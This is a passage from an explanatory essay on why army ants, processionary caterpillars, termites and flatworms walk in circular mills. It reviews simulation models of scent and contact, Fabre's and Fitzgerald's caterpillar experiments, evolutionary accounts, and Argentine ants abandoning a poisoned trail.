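where Cmax is the concentration that saturates the antenna. S reaches half its maximum when the scent is at only one percent of Cmax, and 94 percent of its maximum at a tenth of Cmax. On a very strong trail, both antennae therefore receive nearly the same stimulus, and an ant near the middle has little to steer by.

Before simulating groups of ants, Couzin and Franks tested how far a single simulated ant could follow the trail. As the amount of scent increased, the distance first rose and then fell, as it does in laboratory studies of real ants. On a faint trail, almost any error makes the ant lose its way. On a very strong trail, the ant can turn at right angles to it and walk off.

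This complicates the assumption of Edelstein-Keshet and colleagues that ants stay on a trail better when its scent is stronger. Past some point, more scent could make some ants leave a mill. That point may be high for army ants, though. Real army ants hardly zigzag along a trail, which Couzin and Franks take as a sign that they make very small errors.

### How contact selects a direction

In the model, an ant responds to scent only when no other ant is too close. It turns away and slows down if another ant comes within 0.4 centimeters of the center of its body, or within 1.2 centimeters in a wedge-shaped zone ahead. The wedge represents the reach of a nearly blind army ant's antennae, or its sense of smell at very close range.

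Couzin and Franks took the ants' speeds from film of a raid in Panama. The simulated ants have a target speed of 13 centimeters a second, roughly twice the pace of Beebe's loaded ants.

Each run starts with 50 ants at random points on the track, some facing one way and some the other. That is one ant per centimeter, the same density as the low estimate for Beebe's column. Couzin and Franks measure whether the ants come to agree on a direction with a quantity called F. It is the sum of all the ants' velocities, in which opposite directions cancel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If all 50 ants move at the same speed, F is 0 when 25 go each way, 0.6 when 40 go one way and 10 the other, and 1 when they all go the same way.

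After 100 seconds of simulated time, F was highest at intermediate turning rates and wedge angles, based on the average of 100 runs for each combination. Ants that turn slowly get stuck in front of one another and cause jams. Ants that turn very fast change direction so readily that their headings never line up. A narrow wedge leaves an ant unaware of the traffic ahead, while a wide one makes it dodge ants it would never have hit.

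In the simulation run that Couzin and Franks illustrate, ants turn at up to 1,000 degrees a second. Two ants that meet head-on at full speed close a gap of 1.2 centimeters in about 0.05 seconds, which gives each time to turn roughly 45 degrees. A single meeting therefore only deflects an ant, and turning it around takes several in a row.

The majority probably grows because ants reverse only after repeated meetings with oncoming ants. In a simplified example, 30 ants walk clockwise and 20 counterclockwise. Each head-on meeting involves one ant from each group, so if a single meeting could reverse an ant, the two groups would lose ants to each other at the same rate, and the majority would grow only by luck. If an ant instead reverses only after two meetings in quick succession, its chance of reversing is proportional to the square of the number of oncoming ants. The counterclockwise group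 then loses ants in proportion to 20 × 30², or 18,000, and the clockwise group in proportion to 30 × 20², or 12,000. As the majority grows, it becomes even harder for the remaining ants to walk against it.

One direction of circling gets ahead by chance, and positive feedback then increases its lead. This feedback doesn't depend on any trace the ants leave behind, because an ant influences the others only while it is in their way.

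### Why a raid keeps two-way traffic

On a real raid, ants walk out to hunt and carry prey back along the same trail, and this two-way traffic lasts for hours. Couzin and Franks could reproduce it only after giving each simulated ant a preferred direction, toward the nest or away from it. Traffic flowed best when the ants gave equal weight to this preference and to their surroundings.

Their film of real ants supports the contact part of the model. They traced 113 collisions frame by frame and found that outbound ants turned more sharply than returning ants, many of which were carrying prey. When they gave the simulated ants the same difference in turning, three lanes formed, with returning ants in the middle and outbound ants on both sides, as on the real trail. So there is direct evidence that army ants steer by contact on a raid, but not that they do so in a mill.

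Couzin and Franks write that such "stable bi-directionality has not been observed in circular mills", citing books by Schneirla and Gotwald and *The blind leading the blind in army ant raid patterns*. Their claim covers only stable two-way traffic, so a young mill could have ants going both ways for a while without contradicting it, as the model does at the start. A stricter test would count the ants passing in each direction from the moment the circling starts and check whether the smaller stream shrinks faster as it gets smaller.

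Ants may not get their direction only from contact, however. Couzin and Franks also report that an ant made to turn around on a natural raid trail soon resumes its former direction without needing to touch other ants. They conclude that army ants on a raid have a sense of direction. This fits poorly with Schneirla's idea that ants learn the way to the nest by bumping into nestmates, unless ants can remember the direction once they have learned it. If ants in a mill still had such a memory, two groups with opposite headings could keep passing each other. The lack of stable two-way traffic suggests that the memory fades or that contact overrides it.

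### What the closed track leaves out

The ants in Couzin and Franks's model start on a ring and their scent lasts forever, so the model cannot show a ring forming or fading. The biologist quoted in New Statesman therefore overstates the result by crediting Couzin and Franks with showing that a mill forms through "simple rules of motion governed by direct interactions between individuals".

The assumption of a closed track is more reasonable for some mills than for others. Couzin and Franks say that mills form when a moderate number of ants lose their colony and end up in a confined area, in the laboratory or in the field during exceptionally severe rain. An ant that follows the wall of a dish can end up walking in a closed loop, and the edge of standing water might have the same effect on a forest floor. But no wall surrounded Beebe's ants, whose circuit ran through undergrowth and a hollow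 log.

Simulated ants that lay scent do not always form a ring. In *Pattern Formation and Functionality in Swarm Models*, simulated ants that respond to scent and tend to keep going forward build networks of trails on a blank surface. The surface wraps around, so an ant that leaves one side reappears on the opposite side. Most often the final trail is a fairly straight line that has no end only because of this wrapping.

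### Rings made of two scents

*A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones* (Malíčková, Yates and Boďová, 2015) simulates 150 ants, modeled on Pharaoh's ants, that walk on an open plane and influence one another only through scent, not contact. An ant looking for food lays scent A and follows scent B. An ant looking for the nest does the opposite, so scent A leads toward the nest and scent B toward the food.

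Every half second, a simulated ant takes a step of 4.2 millimeters. If the scent differs enough between its antennae, it also turns 30 degrees toward the stronger side. The comparison is relative, so halving the scent everywhere would leave the turn unchanged. The model adds random error to each heading, and the error grows as the scent gets fainter. Ants on a weakening ring would therefore keep turning in much the same way until the error became large enough to take them off the trail.

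Rings formed in this model without any closed track. An ant looking for food picks up the fresh trail of an ant looking for the nest, which may itself be following the first ant's trail. If their paths happen to curve the right way, they lead each other in a circle.

In the run that Malíčková and colleagues describe, a cluster was circling near the food 750 seconds after the start. Twenty seconds later it included most of the ants on the trail. At around 778 seconds it broke up, and the ants reached the food almost together. Such mills were more likely when the scent the ants followed spread quickly, because its concentration then changed only gradually with distance, and the fresh marks of passing ants could outweigh the cue to the food's location.

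These rings are fully stigmergic, because only traces the ants laid themselves hold them in place. The ants' marking rule also limits how long a ring can last. An ant lays scent for only 80 seconds after leaving the nest or the food. Scent A lasts 200 seconds and scent B 100, so a ring whose ants reached neither place would have no scent left after 280 seconds. The same limit helps the ants drop a useless trail. When Malíčková and colleagues moved the food, the old trail effectively disappeared within about five minutes.

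Army ants mark ground before they have found anything, so the 80-second rule may have no equivalent in a real mill. Malíčková and colleagues suggest, but did not simulate, that ants using a single scent could "mill futilely" until the scent spread out or decayed. If the circling ants kept renewing the scent, though, it would not fade until they slowed down, strayed or died.

### A ring that absorbed a trail

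The largest simulated mill appears in *Spontaneous trail formation in populations of auto-chemotactic walkers* (Mokhtari, Patterson and Höfling, 2021). The agents are disks that move at a constant speed and leave droplets of scent behind. Disks that overlap push one another apart, but only the droplets and random drift change their heading.

Each droplet keeps the heading of the agent that laid it. An agent adds up the influence of every droplet in range and turns to match their headings, at the rate

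μ × sum of sin(ϑ − φ)

where φ is the agent's own heading, ϑ is the heading stored in a droplet, and μ is the strength of the response. An agent already moving the same way as a droplet gets no turn from it, while one crossing at a right angle gets the largest turn.

Mokhtari and colleagues chose parameter values close to those of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*. On that scale, the agents move at 2 centimeters a second across a square one meter wide that wraps around at the edges. Each leaves a droplet every 5 seconds, or every 10 centimeters, and the droplet lasts 100 seconds. An agent senses droplets only within 0.75 centimeters, so a lone agent's trail is mostly gaps that other agents have to fill.

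The result depends on s, the strength of an agent's response relative to the random drift in its heading. With about five droplets in range on average, 3 percent of agents followed a long trail when s was 0.5, 27 percent when it was 1, and 67 percent when it was 5. Adding agents had much the same effect as strengthening the response, because it left more droplets in range.

When both the response and the density were high, some trails became crooked and some closed into rings. The turning rule helps explain why. With five droplets in range at right angles to an agent's path and an s of 0.5, the tightest curve the agent can walk has a radius of about 40 centimeters. With 30 droplets and an s of 10, the radius is about a third of a centimeter. Agents that respond strongly can therefore follow a trail wherever it bends, including back onto itself, while a weak response limits them to gentle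 curves.

At those higher settings, a ring of more than 2,000 agents formed next to a long, straight trail. By the model's density formula, the square held about 8,500 agents, so the ring contained nearly a quarter of them. The two coexisted for a long time before the ring absorbed the trail. Mokhtari and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but a likely one is the sum in the turning rule. A dense ring turns a passing agent more strongly than a thinner trail does, and once the agent joins the ring, it adds its own droplets.

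On any ring less than two meters in circumference, each agent would return to its starting point before its first droplets had disappeared. The group would then be following a trail that it kept renewing, with no outside input, as army ants do in the popular account.

However, the model has no food or nest, so the lasting trail that the ring absorbed was no more useful than the ring itself. The simulation therefore does not show that a mill can draw ants away from a trail that feeds the colony. On such a trail, prey would keep drawing ants back.

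The droplets record which way each agent was going, so they can give the whole ring a common direction. Army ant trails apparently have no built-in direction. Mokhtari and colleagues ran a few simulations with droplets that marked a line but not a direction along it. Long trails still formed, but the researchers call these results preliminary and do not report whether large rings also still formed.

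### Why the ants do not all run to the middle

An ant that only moved toward stronger scent would go to the most heavily marked spot and stay there, so a ring needs something that keeps the ants away from its center. In *Lane formation and aggregation spots in a model of ants* (2024), simulated ants attracted to scent sometimes collapse into stationary clusters and sometimes gather into a moving one.

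Das (2017), in *Exploring the Ant Mill*, written in a research program for school students, proposes that this something is the ants' tendency to keep going straight, which she calls memory. Her model tracks the density of ants, ρ, the concentration of scent, g, and the average velocity at each point. Scent builds up where there are ants and decays in proportion to its strength, and ants accelerate toward stronger scent. For ants circling at speed v and distance r from the center, the two tendencies balance when

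v² / r = −b × dg/dr

The left side is the acceleration needed to keep an ant on its circle. The right side is the pull of the scent, and b is the strength of that pull. The pull points inward if the scent gets weaker with distance. A planet stays in orbit through the same kind of balance.

Das found a solution in which the ants circle in a pattern that doesn't change over time. The density in her solution grows without limit toward the center, so she cuts out the center and studies only the area between an inner and an outer edge. The equations therefore don't produce the hole in the middle.

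The solution also has trouble holding a fixed group of ants. In a steady state, the scent at each point is proportional to the density of ants there, g = λρ. Putting this into her density equation gives an outward flow of ants proportional to

−(dρ/dr) × α / (α + βλρ)

where α and β describe how the ants respond to scent. If no ants enter or leave, this flow has to be zero everywhere, which requires the density to be the same everywhere. Then the scent is uniform too, nothing pulls the ants inward, and the circling stops. A ring that is denser near the center can persist in this model only if new ants keep arriving at the inner edge and others keep leaving at the outer one. A real mill has no such supply.

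Das concludes that the ring is stable when b is large because a matrix describing small disturbances has a norm above 1. The norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any disturbance. In her calculation, a disturbance stretched by a factor above 1 shrinks at the next step. Her result therefore shows that at least one disturbance dies out, but the ring is stable only if all of them do. Her equations give a plausible reason why ants might circle a strong patch of scent without running into it, but they do not establish that a group of ants can keep such a ring going.

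### Trail or contact

A model can also produce a ring because its designers put one in. In *A General Statistical Mechanics Framework for the Collective Motion of Animals* (2021), a "death mill" forms because the leader ant is programmed with a desire to lay a circular trail and the others with a desire to follow it, so the result shows only that the followers will follow a circle.

Collective turning does not require scent either. *Non-reciprocal visual perception and polar alignment drive collective states in chiral active particles* (2026) describes simulated particles that see their neighbors, line up with them and have a built-in tendency to turn. Some of them form clusters that travel in circles. These clusters only loosely resemble a mill, because all the particles in a cluster face the same way at any moment, while ants on opposite sides of a mill face opposite ways.

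The simulations of Malíčková and Mokhtari and their colleagues are the best theoretical support for calling an ant mill stigmergic. They show that scent alone can form a ring and maintain it, at least for a while. Neither simulation represents army ants, and both depend on marks that army ants may not lay. Couzin and Franks modeled an army ant species and checked their rules against film of it, but their simulated ants leave no traces. Their model supports the view that contact gets the ants walking in the same direction.

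The two explanations are compatible, since scent can keep the ants on the path while contact sets their direction. But none of these models has ants that both lay an undirected trail and turn each other around by touch, so whether the two together produce a lasting ring remains untested.

*Emergent dynamical phases and collective motion in termites* (2025) calls it "unwarranted" to claim that trail pheromones play a role in milling, since circular paths lead to no food. Even if this argument holds for termites, it does not apply to army ants, which lay scent before they find food.

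The circular-trail experiment by Topoff and colleagues is still the clearest evidence that a real army ant can follow a trail by scent alone. They used a fresh paper disk for each trial, so earlier ants' marks could not have helped. But their tunnel pointed each ant along the trail, so the experiment cannot show whether an ant can tell from scent which way to go.

With a small change, it could test the models against each other. An experimenter could let a mill run in one direction, remove all the ants, and release new ones one at a time, at right angles to the abandoned ring. If the scent marks carry a direction, as Mokhtari and colleagues assume, most of the new ants should turn the way the mill was going. If contact sets the direction, about half should go each way until there are enough ants on the ring to run into one another often, and only then should they start to move in the same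 direction.

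## Caterpillars, termites and flatworms that circle

A biologist has already separated the effects of scent and touch by experiment in one other animal that walks in rings, the pine processionary caterpillar (*Thaumetopoea pityocampa*). This caterpillar is the larva of a moth from southern Europe and North Africa. It spends the winter with its siblings in a silk nest in a pine tree and leaves at night to eat needles. Schneirla compared his ants with these caterpillars, whose best-known ring formed by accident on a flowerpot.

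### A week on the rim of a pot

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre kept nests of processionary caterpillars in his greenhouse. The caterpillars walk in single file, each touching the rear of the one ahead and adding a thread of silk to the path. In *The Life of the Caterpillar*, Fabre (1916) describes wondering whether they would follow a silk path that had no end. He first tried to bend the silk from behind a procession around to the front, but it broke, or the leader refused to step on it.

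Just before noon on January 30, 1896, a column of caterpillars climbed a large palm pot and set off along the rim, which was 1.35 meters around. Fifteen minutes later, the leader was back where it had started on the rim. Fabre swept away the caterpillars that were still climbing, then brushed every thread off the sides of the pot so that no silk connected the ring to the ground.

The caterpillars walked about 9 centimeters a minute, or one lap every 15 minutes. Their silk soon formed a ribbon about 2 millimeters wide. In one place the path dipped under the ledge and came back up about 20 centimeters farther on, and the caterpillars followed this detour all week.

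Cold and exhaustion kept breaking the ring. On freezing nights the caterpillars bunched in heaps, and in the morning some had no caterpillar in front to follow. On the third day, one woke beside the track and led six others into the pot. They climbed the palm, found nothing they could eat, and followed their own thread back to the ring. Half the group took the same side path the next day and also came back. On the sixth day, five caterpillars got halfway down the outside of the pot before climbing back up, although Fabre had left pine needles near its foot.

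Two days later, the caterpillars came down along the threads left from these excursions, and by sunset they were all back in the nest. Fabre mentions no deaths. Allowing half of the seven days for rest, he calculated that the caterpillars had walked 453 meters, or about 335 laps.

Beebe's column also broke up when other ants followed a stray. But the caterpillars' early side paths led back to the ring, so leaving it was not enough to escape. Fabre had also removed the silk on the side of the pot, which the caterpillars could have followed out. If he had left it there, they might have gone home the first evening.

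The caterpillars' repeated detour under the ledge is the best evidence that they were following a trace. In an unbroken ring, touch alone could preserve a detour, because each caterpillar follows the one ahead. But this ring broke up several times, and the caterpillars still dipped under the ledge at the same place when they lined up again. Something on the rim must have marked the route, unless the shape of the pot steered them there.

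### Silk, scent and touch

Fitzgerald (2003), in *Role of trail pheromone in foraging and processionary behavior*, found that the caterpillars follow a scent, which they leave by brushing the tips of their abdomens on the ground. Fabre had thought they followed silk. In experiments Fitzgerald later described in the magazine Natural History, he plugged the caterpillars' silk-spinning organs. They still lined up, and a newcomer could still follow their path hours later. When he also sealed the area that releases the scent, a newcomer could no longer follow the path, but the caterpillars still walked in processions.

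Touch kept those processions together. Fitzgerald pulled the skin of a dead caterpillar over a stick and led a procession wherever he liked by moving the stick slowly in front of it. Skin from an unrelated species worked too. When the cues conflict, caterpillars follow the touch of the hairs on the rear of the caterpillar ahead rather than scent or silk.

Fabre's experiments could not have shown this. When he took a caterpillar out of the middle of a procession and cut away the silk under it, the procession usually split in two. But because he removed both, either loss could have caused the split. Fitzgerald removed only the caterpillar, during the long marches over the ground that the caterpillars make before they pupate. The caterpillar behind the gap searched frantically, then led the rear group off in a new direction, and no group crossed the gap.

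Fitzgerald also doubted that scent and touch could have kept Fabre's caterpillars circling for a week. He put 17 caterpillars in a round enclosure on a tabletop, and they formed a ring against the wall. When he removed the wall after half an hour, they kept circling for another two minutes on average, then marched off in a straight line. Younger caterpillars, which depend more on trails, kept circling for an average of two and a half hours, and one group circled for 12 hours. Fitzgerald suspects that Fabre's caterpillars were stuck on the rim because they were reluctant to go down the steep, smooth side of the pot.

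Fabre had considered this explanation and rejected it. The caterpillars had climbed up without trouble, and they walked upside down under the ledge on every lap. The five that turned back halfway down fit Fitzgerald's explanation better, though they may just have been searching for a trail.

The tabletop experiment shows that touching a neighbor and walking on fresh scent are not enough to keep older caterpillars in a ring for long. It doesn't settle what happened on the pot, because Fitzgerald's caterpillars had marked their circle for only half an hour before he removed the wall, while Fabre's had circled for about ten hours by the first evening. Caterpillars prefer trails that more of their siblings have marked, according to SUNY Cortland's *Pine Processionary Caterpillar Thaumetopoea pityocampa*, so a heavily used trail might have kept them circling longer. A fairer comparison would use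 caterpillars of the same age and equally old trails on a tabletop and on a rim.

It is also unclear why the caterpillars did not go back down the way they had come after Fabre brushed away the silk. They had just climbed the side of the pot, and Fitzgerald found that a lone caterpillar could follow a trail a day after a procession had passed. If the brush removed only the silk, a scent trail still led down. Perhaps it removed enough scent too, or the caterpillars never touched the old trail. *The sensory ecology of caterpillars* supports the second possibility, reporting that trail-following caterpillars probably detect these scents by contact rather than by smelling them from a distance.

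My guess is that the drop at the rim discouraged caterpillars from leaving, and that the trail brought back those that strayed to the same line.

### Termites in a closed dish

Termites also circle. The 2025 preprint *Emergent dynamical phases and collective motion in termites* compares this milling with two other group behaviors, wandering in no visible pattern and packing together in a nearly motionless cluster. The researchers filmed groups of 3 to 70 *Cornitermes cumulans* for 55 minutes on filter paper in closed dishes. Crowding affected the termites' behavior, and those in the same mill could walk in opposite directions at the same time.

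The preprint describes what triggers milling as "elusive and largely unknown". Its case against trail scent is that a circle leads to no food.

Workers of the termite *Odontotermes formosanus* lay and follow exploratory trails out of the nest before any of them has found food, as Wen, Ji and Sillam-Dussès (2014) describe in *Trail Communication Regulated by Two Trail Pheromone Components in the Fungus-Growing Termite*. In their study, the number of termites in the search area leveled off at about 280. Both components of the trail scent guide exploring workers, and one also recruits nestmates once there is food.

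Termite workers that had spent two hours in a dish without food followed either scent component at a millionth of a billionth of a gram per centimeter of trail, so confinement without food does not stop termites from responding to scent. Similarly, Perna, Granovskiy, Garnier and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants*, saw ants form and reinforce trails in an arena that never contained food.

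An experiment with empty arenas is more similar to the milling study. In *Emergence of Dynamical Networks in Termites*, Devers, Bonavita and Jost (2024) analyzed films of 106 *Procornitermes araujoi* walking for 20 minutes in round arenas 24 or 40 centimeters across. The termites had no food or nest to walk to, but they still concentrated on a few paths, mostly along the wall.

Devers and colleagues compared real termites with simulated ones that moved along the same network of paths and simply preferred gentle turns to sharp ones. The simulated termites also favored the wall, but less strongly. A termite that avoids sharp turns can therefore circle a walled dish without scent or neighbors to guide it.

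The researchers attribute the real termites' stronger preference to pheromone, but they did not measure any. Their simulation left out touch as well as scent, so a tendency to keep in contact with a wall or with one another might also explain the difference.

The scent would at least last long enough. Devers and colleagues use a half-life of 16 minutes for this species and a walking speed of 1 centimeter a second. At that speed, a lap along the wall of the smaller arena takes about 75 seconds, in which a mark loses only about 5 percent of its strength. If the scent of *Cornitermes cumulans* lasts about as long, the trail in a mill would have ample time to build up during a 55-minute film. (It may fade faster on filter paper, as the Pharaoh's ants' trail did on newspaper.)

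Termites moving in both directions could still be following scent, if they can follow a trail both ways as army ants do. But the two-way traffic suggests that termites can circle without all heading the same way as their neighbors, unlike the ants in Couzin and Franks's simulation.

So the preprint's argument fails, although its conclusion about how milling starts could still be right. The first termite around a clean dish has no trail to follow. The wall could start the circling and scent could sustain it later, or the wall alone could do both. Experimenters could help settle this by replacing one group's filter paper every few minutes and disturbing a second group just as much while leaving its old paper in place. If both groups circled equally well, the trail would be unnecessary.

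### Green worms in a tide pool

The flatworm *Symsagittifera roscoffensis* is about 1.7 millimeters long and gets its food from algae living in its body. *The chimerical and multifaceted marine acoel Symsagittifera roscoffensis* (Bailly et al., 2014) notes that the worm dies without them. At low tide during the day, the worms come out of the sand into shallow pools, where the algae get sunlight.

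In a dish, a few worms swim side by side, and larger numbers form mills. The biologist Nigel Franks told National Geographic that they formed mills "at the drop of a hat". Franks, who had also worked on the army ant experiments and the closed-track model, then looked for mills on a beach in Guernsey with two colleagues.

Sendova-Franks, Franks and Worley photographed the worms around ten marked boulders once a day for five days in June 2017 (*Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach*, 2018). They saw two mills while doing this and two more by chance, and filmed three of the four. One was a pair of mills side by side, turning in opposite directions, so that the worms swam the same way where the two met. Each mill was 20 to 30 millimeters across, in water about 5 millimeters deep. The pools were wider than the mills, so the worms were not just following the edge.

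The smaller mills had empty centers, while the larger ones were filled with worms. Sendova-Franks and colleagues suggest that worms join on the outside and push the others inward until those in the middle can hardly move. The mill would thus pull scattered worms together into a dense film. They think such a film, under a layer of mucus, absorbs light well for the algae.

A flatworm mill doesn't need a trail, since the worms only have to line up with their neighbors and avoid bumping into them. It would also bring itself to an end, because the worms would have less room to swim as more of them joined. In an ant mill, by contrast, more ants make the trail stronger.

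The hollow and filled mills fit this account, but they were separate mills, and nobody reports seeing a hollow one fill up. A large crowd might fill the middle from the start. Sendova-Franks and colleagues also take the frequency of mills as evidence that milling benefits the worms. This argument is weaker, because animals can do something often without benefiting from it. There were patches of worms around all ten boulders on every day of the study, but only two mills were seen during the daily photography. Either most mills are too brief to be seen on a daily visit, or the worms can gather without milling.

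In *Image of the Day*, a short item in The Scientist, Charuchandra reports that the circling helps the algae photosynthesize, but this is still a hypothesis. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that milling worms form a dense film faster than the same number of worms that don't mill, and that each worm's algae then photosynthesize more. They might not, because closely packed worms could shade one another. Measuring the oxygen that the algae release per worm would show whether joining the film increases photosynthesis.

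The same team made this kind of comparison for another behavior. When a wave stirs up the water, the worms curl up and tangle into clumps, which sink. In *Social flocculation in plant–animal worms*, Worley, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2019) turned a tube of seawater upside down to disturb the worms inside and timed their descent. Clumps sank about 50 percent faster than single worms could swim down. The researchers inferred, but did not measure, that reaching the bottom sooner saves worms from being washed out to sea.

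An observer therefore cannot tell from a ring alone how the animals keep it going or whether it helps them. Sendova-Franks and colleagues also list circling in fish, which they regard as useful because fish always move. A circling school can keep swimming while staying in place, but army ants that stay in place get no closer to food or their colony.

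## Why army ants still circle, and how other ants leave a bad trail

In *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History*, Delsuc (2003) argues that mills persist because army ants inherited a way of hunting that they cannot give up. He calls mills the "evolutionary price" of that way of hunting, to explain why they survive when natural selection would seem likely to eliminate a behavior that exhausts the workers and brings the colony nothing.

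That way of hunting is one of a set of traits that biologists call the army ant syndrome. Army ants forage only in groups, their colonies move often, and their wingless queens lay enormous numbers of eggs. Because an army ant never forages alone, it has to follow the trail and its nestmates, even when they lead into a mill.

### One origin or several

Delsuc was responding to a study that the entomologist Seán Brady had published earlier the same year. Biologists had long thought that the syndrome evolved more than once. *Convergent Evolution of the Army Ant Syndrome and Congruence in Big-Data Phylogenetics* (Borowiec, 2019) explains that they knew army ants spread poorly and assumed the ants had appeared after the southern supercontinent Gondwana broke up around 100 million years ago. Ants whose queens have to walk could hardly have crossed an ocean, so biologists reasoned that army ants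 must have evolved the same traits separately on different continents. Brady concluded instead that the syndrome arose once, about 100 million years ago, and that no lineage had lost it since.

This result supports the word "trapped." If all army ants have kept every part of the syndrome for that long, the parts may depend on one another so closely that no lineage can lose strict trail following and survive.

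Brady's later work made the single origin less certain. *The rise of army ants and their relatives* (Brady, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) compared 11 genes in army ants and their close relatives. One statistical method gave a probability of at least 99 percent that all army ants form a single branch of the family tree. Another method, which repeats the analysis on resampled data, recovered that branch in only 53 or 71 percent of the repeats, depending on the model of DNA change. The high probability also appeared only when the researchers included the fastest-changing parts of the genes. Those parts can mislead because two lineages that have each changed a lot will share some changes by coincidence. But the trees that split army ants into separate branches had little support either.

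Borowiec used far more data, 2,166 stretches of DNA from 155 species covering all 27 genera of the subfamily. The full data set gave conflicting trees, one of which grouped all the army ants together. Most of the conflict disappeared when he kept only slowly changing DNA, or only DNA with a similar chemical makeup across the species. In those trees, the closest relatives of the American army ants are American ants that are not army ants, which suggests that army ants evolved separately in the Americas and the Old World.

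He also checked whether coincidental similarity was distorting the tree. In some analyses of the full data, the American army ants appeared next to *Aenictus*, an Old World genus whose DNA has changed a lot. When he removed *Aenictus*, they appeared next to their American relatives instead, so its presence had affected their position in the tree.

A single origin would also mean that several lineages later lost the syndrome. Borowiec considers this unlikely, because no known species in the large army ant genera has lost any part of it. The lack of known losses could be partly due to naming, since biologists would not call an ant that had lost the whole syndrome an army ant. But if such an ant had evolved deep within one of those genera, its DNA would still show its descent.

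Separate origins now look more likely than a single one. Biologists assume the African genus *Aenictogiton* is an army ant because of its relatives and the anatomy of its males, but nobody has observed how its workers behave.

### What is left of the trap

Delsuc's argument depends on lineages keeping strict trail following once they have it, whether or not the army ant syndrome had a single origin. On Borowiec's tree, both groups of army ants kept the whole syndrome, though they have had less time to lose it than Brady thought. Borowiec estimates that the living American army ants share an ancestor from about 28 million years ago, and that the main Old World lineages separated about 58 million years ago.

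A second origin weakens the idea that the ants are stuck with these traits, though. A set of traits that evolved twice is probably useful, so each group may have kept it because it stayed useful. A long record without losses would look the same whether the ants could not change or had nothing to gain by changing.

The family trees also track the army ant syndrome rather than milling, which neither Brady and colleagues nor Borowiec lists as part of the syndrome. The mills that Beebe, Schneirla and Wheeler described all involved American species, so their reports are not evidence that milling is older than the common ancestor of the American army ants, which lived 28 million years ago.

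Strict trail following may not have begun with army ants. The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, belongs to the same subfamily but lives in small colonies and sends out scouts. Harvard University's *How army ants' iconic mass raids evolved* describes how Vikram Chandra, Asaf Gal and Daniel Kronauer filmed its raids. In a colony of 25, a scout that found a fire ant pupa laid a trail home, and her nestmates followed it to the prey.

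As the researchers increased the colonies from 10 to 100 ants, the workers left the nest to search at closer to the same time. Two colonies of 5,000, about ten times the natural size, raided much as army ants do. The ants set out spontaneously, their trails branched toward several prey, and they recruited one another at the front of the raid instead of in the nest. The team concluded that growth in colony size could have turned the older kind of raid into the army ant kind, with little change in the rules each ant follows.

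If the same holds for mills, army ants circle because there are so many of them, not because they follow trails more rigidly than their relatives. An experimenter could test this by cutting off groups of 50, 500 and 5,000 clonal raider ants from their nests, in arenas sized to keep crowding equal. If only the large groups circled, group size would be the likely cause. If no group circled under conditions in which army ants do, Delsuc's case for something particular to army ants would be stronger.

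### A rule that pays on almost every raid

A simpler explanation, which needs no trap, may be that following the trail and the ants ahead helps the colony on nearly every raid, and the same rule produces a mill when the path closes into a loop. Mills seem to be rare and usually catch a tiny part of a colony, so the harm they do may be too small to outweigh the rule's benefits.

Let p be the chance that a raid produces a mill, G the extra food that strict trail following brings in on an ordinary raid, and L the cost of a mill, also measured in food. The rule pays as long as

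(1 − p) × G > p × L

Science News' *Ant Traffic Flow* reports that an army ant colony catches some 3,000 invertebrates an hour over a 10-hour working day, or about 30,000 a day. Suppose strict trail following accounts for only 1 percent of this, or 300 prey, and one raid in 365 ends with 500 workers dead in a mill. Strict trail following then benefits the colony unless losing those workers hurts it more than losing about 109,000 prey (364 × 300), or 218 for each worker.

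Raising one army ant worker cannot take 218 prey. At that rate, a full day's catch would raise about 137 workers, and a colony of 400,000 would need eight years to replace its workforce. Real colonies raise a large new brood every four to six weeks.

Large colonies may use especially few resources to make each worker. OIST's *Ant societies rose by trading individual protection for collective power* describes research showing that ants with large colonies put less into each worker's cuticle, the hard outer layer that is among the tissues that take the most resources to make. The research does not concern mills, but it fits the idea that a big colony can lose a few hundred workers without much harm.

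Beebe's column is the exception, because a ring containing nearly all that remained of a colony could destroy the colony, making L very large. But army ants are unlikely to have evolved to cope with a chemical attack.

The explanations differ on what would happen to ants that leave a ring sooner than others. If army ants are in an evolutionary trap, such ants do not arise, or their colonies fail for some reason other than poor hunting. If mills are a by-product, such ants could arise, but their colonies would hunt less well, or mills would be too rare for the difference to matter.

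To test this, biologists would need to isolate groups of ants from many colonies, time how long each group circles, and weigh the prey those colonies bring home. If there is a trade-off, colonies whose workers leave rings quickly should bring home less prey. If they bring home just as much, the by-product explanation could still be right, but only if mills are rare enough to make almost no difference. Biologists would have to count mills per raid in the forest to check how rare they are. Comparing sisters raised in different colonies would show whether the tendency to leave is heritable.

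Some evidence suggests that ants can follow trails more loosely without losing much efficiency. Longhorn crazy ants carrying large loads treat their nestmates' scent marks as a rough guide and sometimes head off in arbitrary directions, even with nothing in the way. CNRS News' *crazy ants make the right moves* reports that, in a mathematical model, this randomness keeps an ant out of dead ends and gets it to its destination in close to the shortest possible time. But steering a load around obstacles is a different task from holding a raid together, so the same looseness might be more harmful to army ants.

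### Argentine ants and poisoned sugar

Some ants do abandon a trail that harms them. The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, lays long trunk trails that can last for months or years, with temporary side trails to food. Zanola, Czaczkes and Josens (2024), in *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*, tested whether the ants would give up a side trail to food that tasted good but was poisonous.

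The researchers set up two small bridges on the campus of the University of Buenos Aires, at least seven meters apart on the same trunk trail. Each led to a platform with sugar water, and moats kept the ants from reaching it any other way. Once both bridges were busy, the researchers put plain sugar water on one platform and sugar water with 3 percent boric acid, a slow poison, on the other.

The poison's taste did not put the ants off. Beside the trunk trail, 97.8 percent of the ants that touched a drop of poisoned sugar drank it, compared with 98.4 percent for plain sugar. Only 15.7 percent drank sugar with bitter quinine, which shows that the test could detect a food that ants reject.

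In one experiment, the researchers counted ants every hour for eight hours and repeated the procedure six times. Traffic to the poison did not drop significantly in the first two hours. It was down by 43 percent after three hours, 58 percent after four, 70 percent after five and 79 percent after six, and then leveled off. Traffic to the plain sugar stayed high, so the drop did not happen because the colony had had enough sugar.

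A second experiment, with five repeats, followed the trails for four days. By the first morning after the switch, traffic on the poisoned bridge was about 75 percent below its starting level, and it stayed low. That morning, the trunk trail beside the bridge was still as busy as before. Traffic there fell later in the day, and about two days after the switch the decline had reached four meters in either direction.

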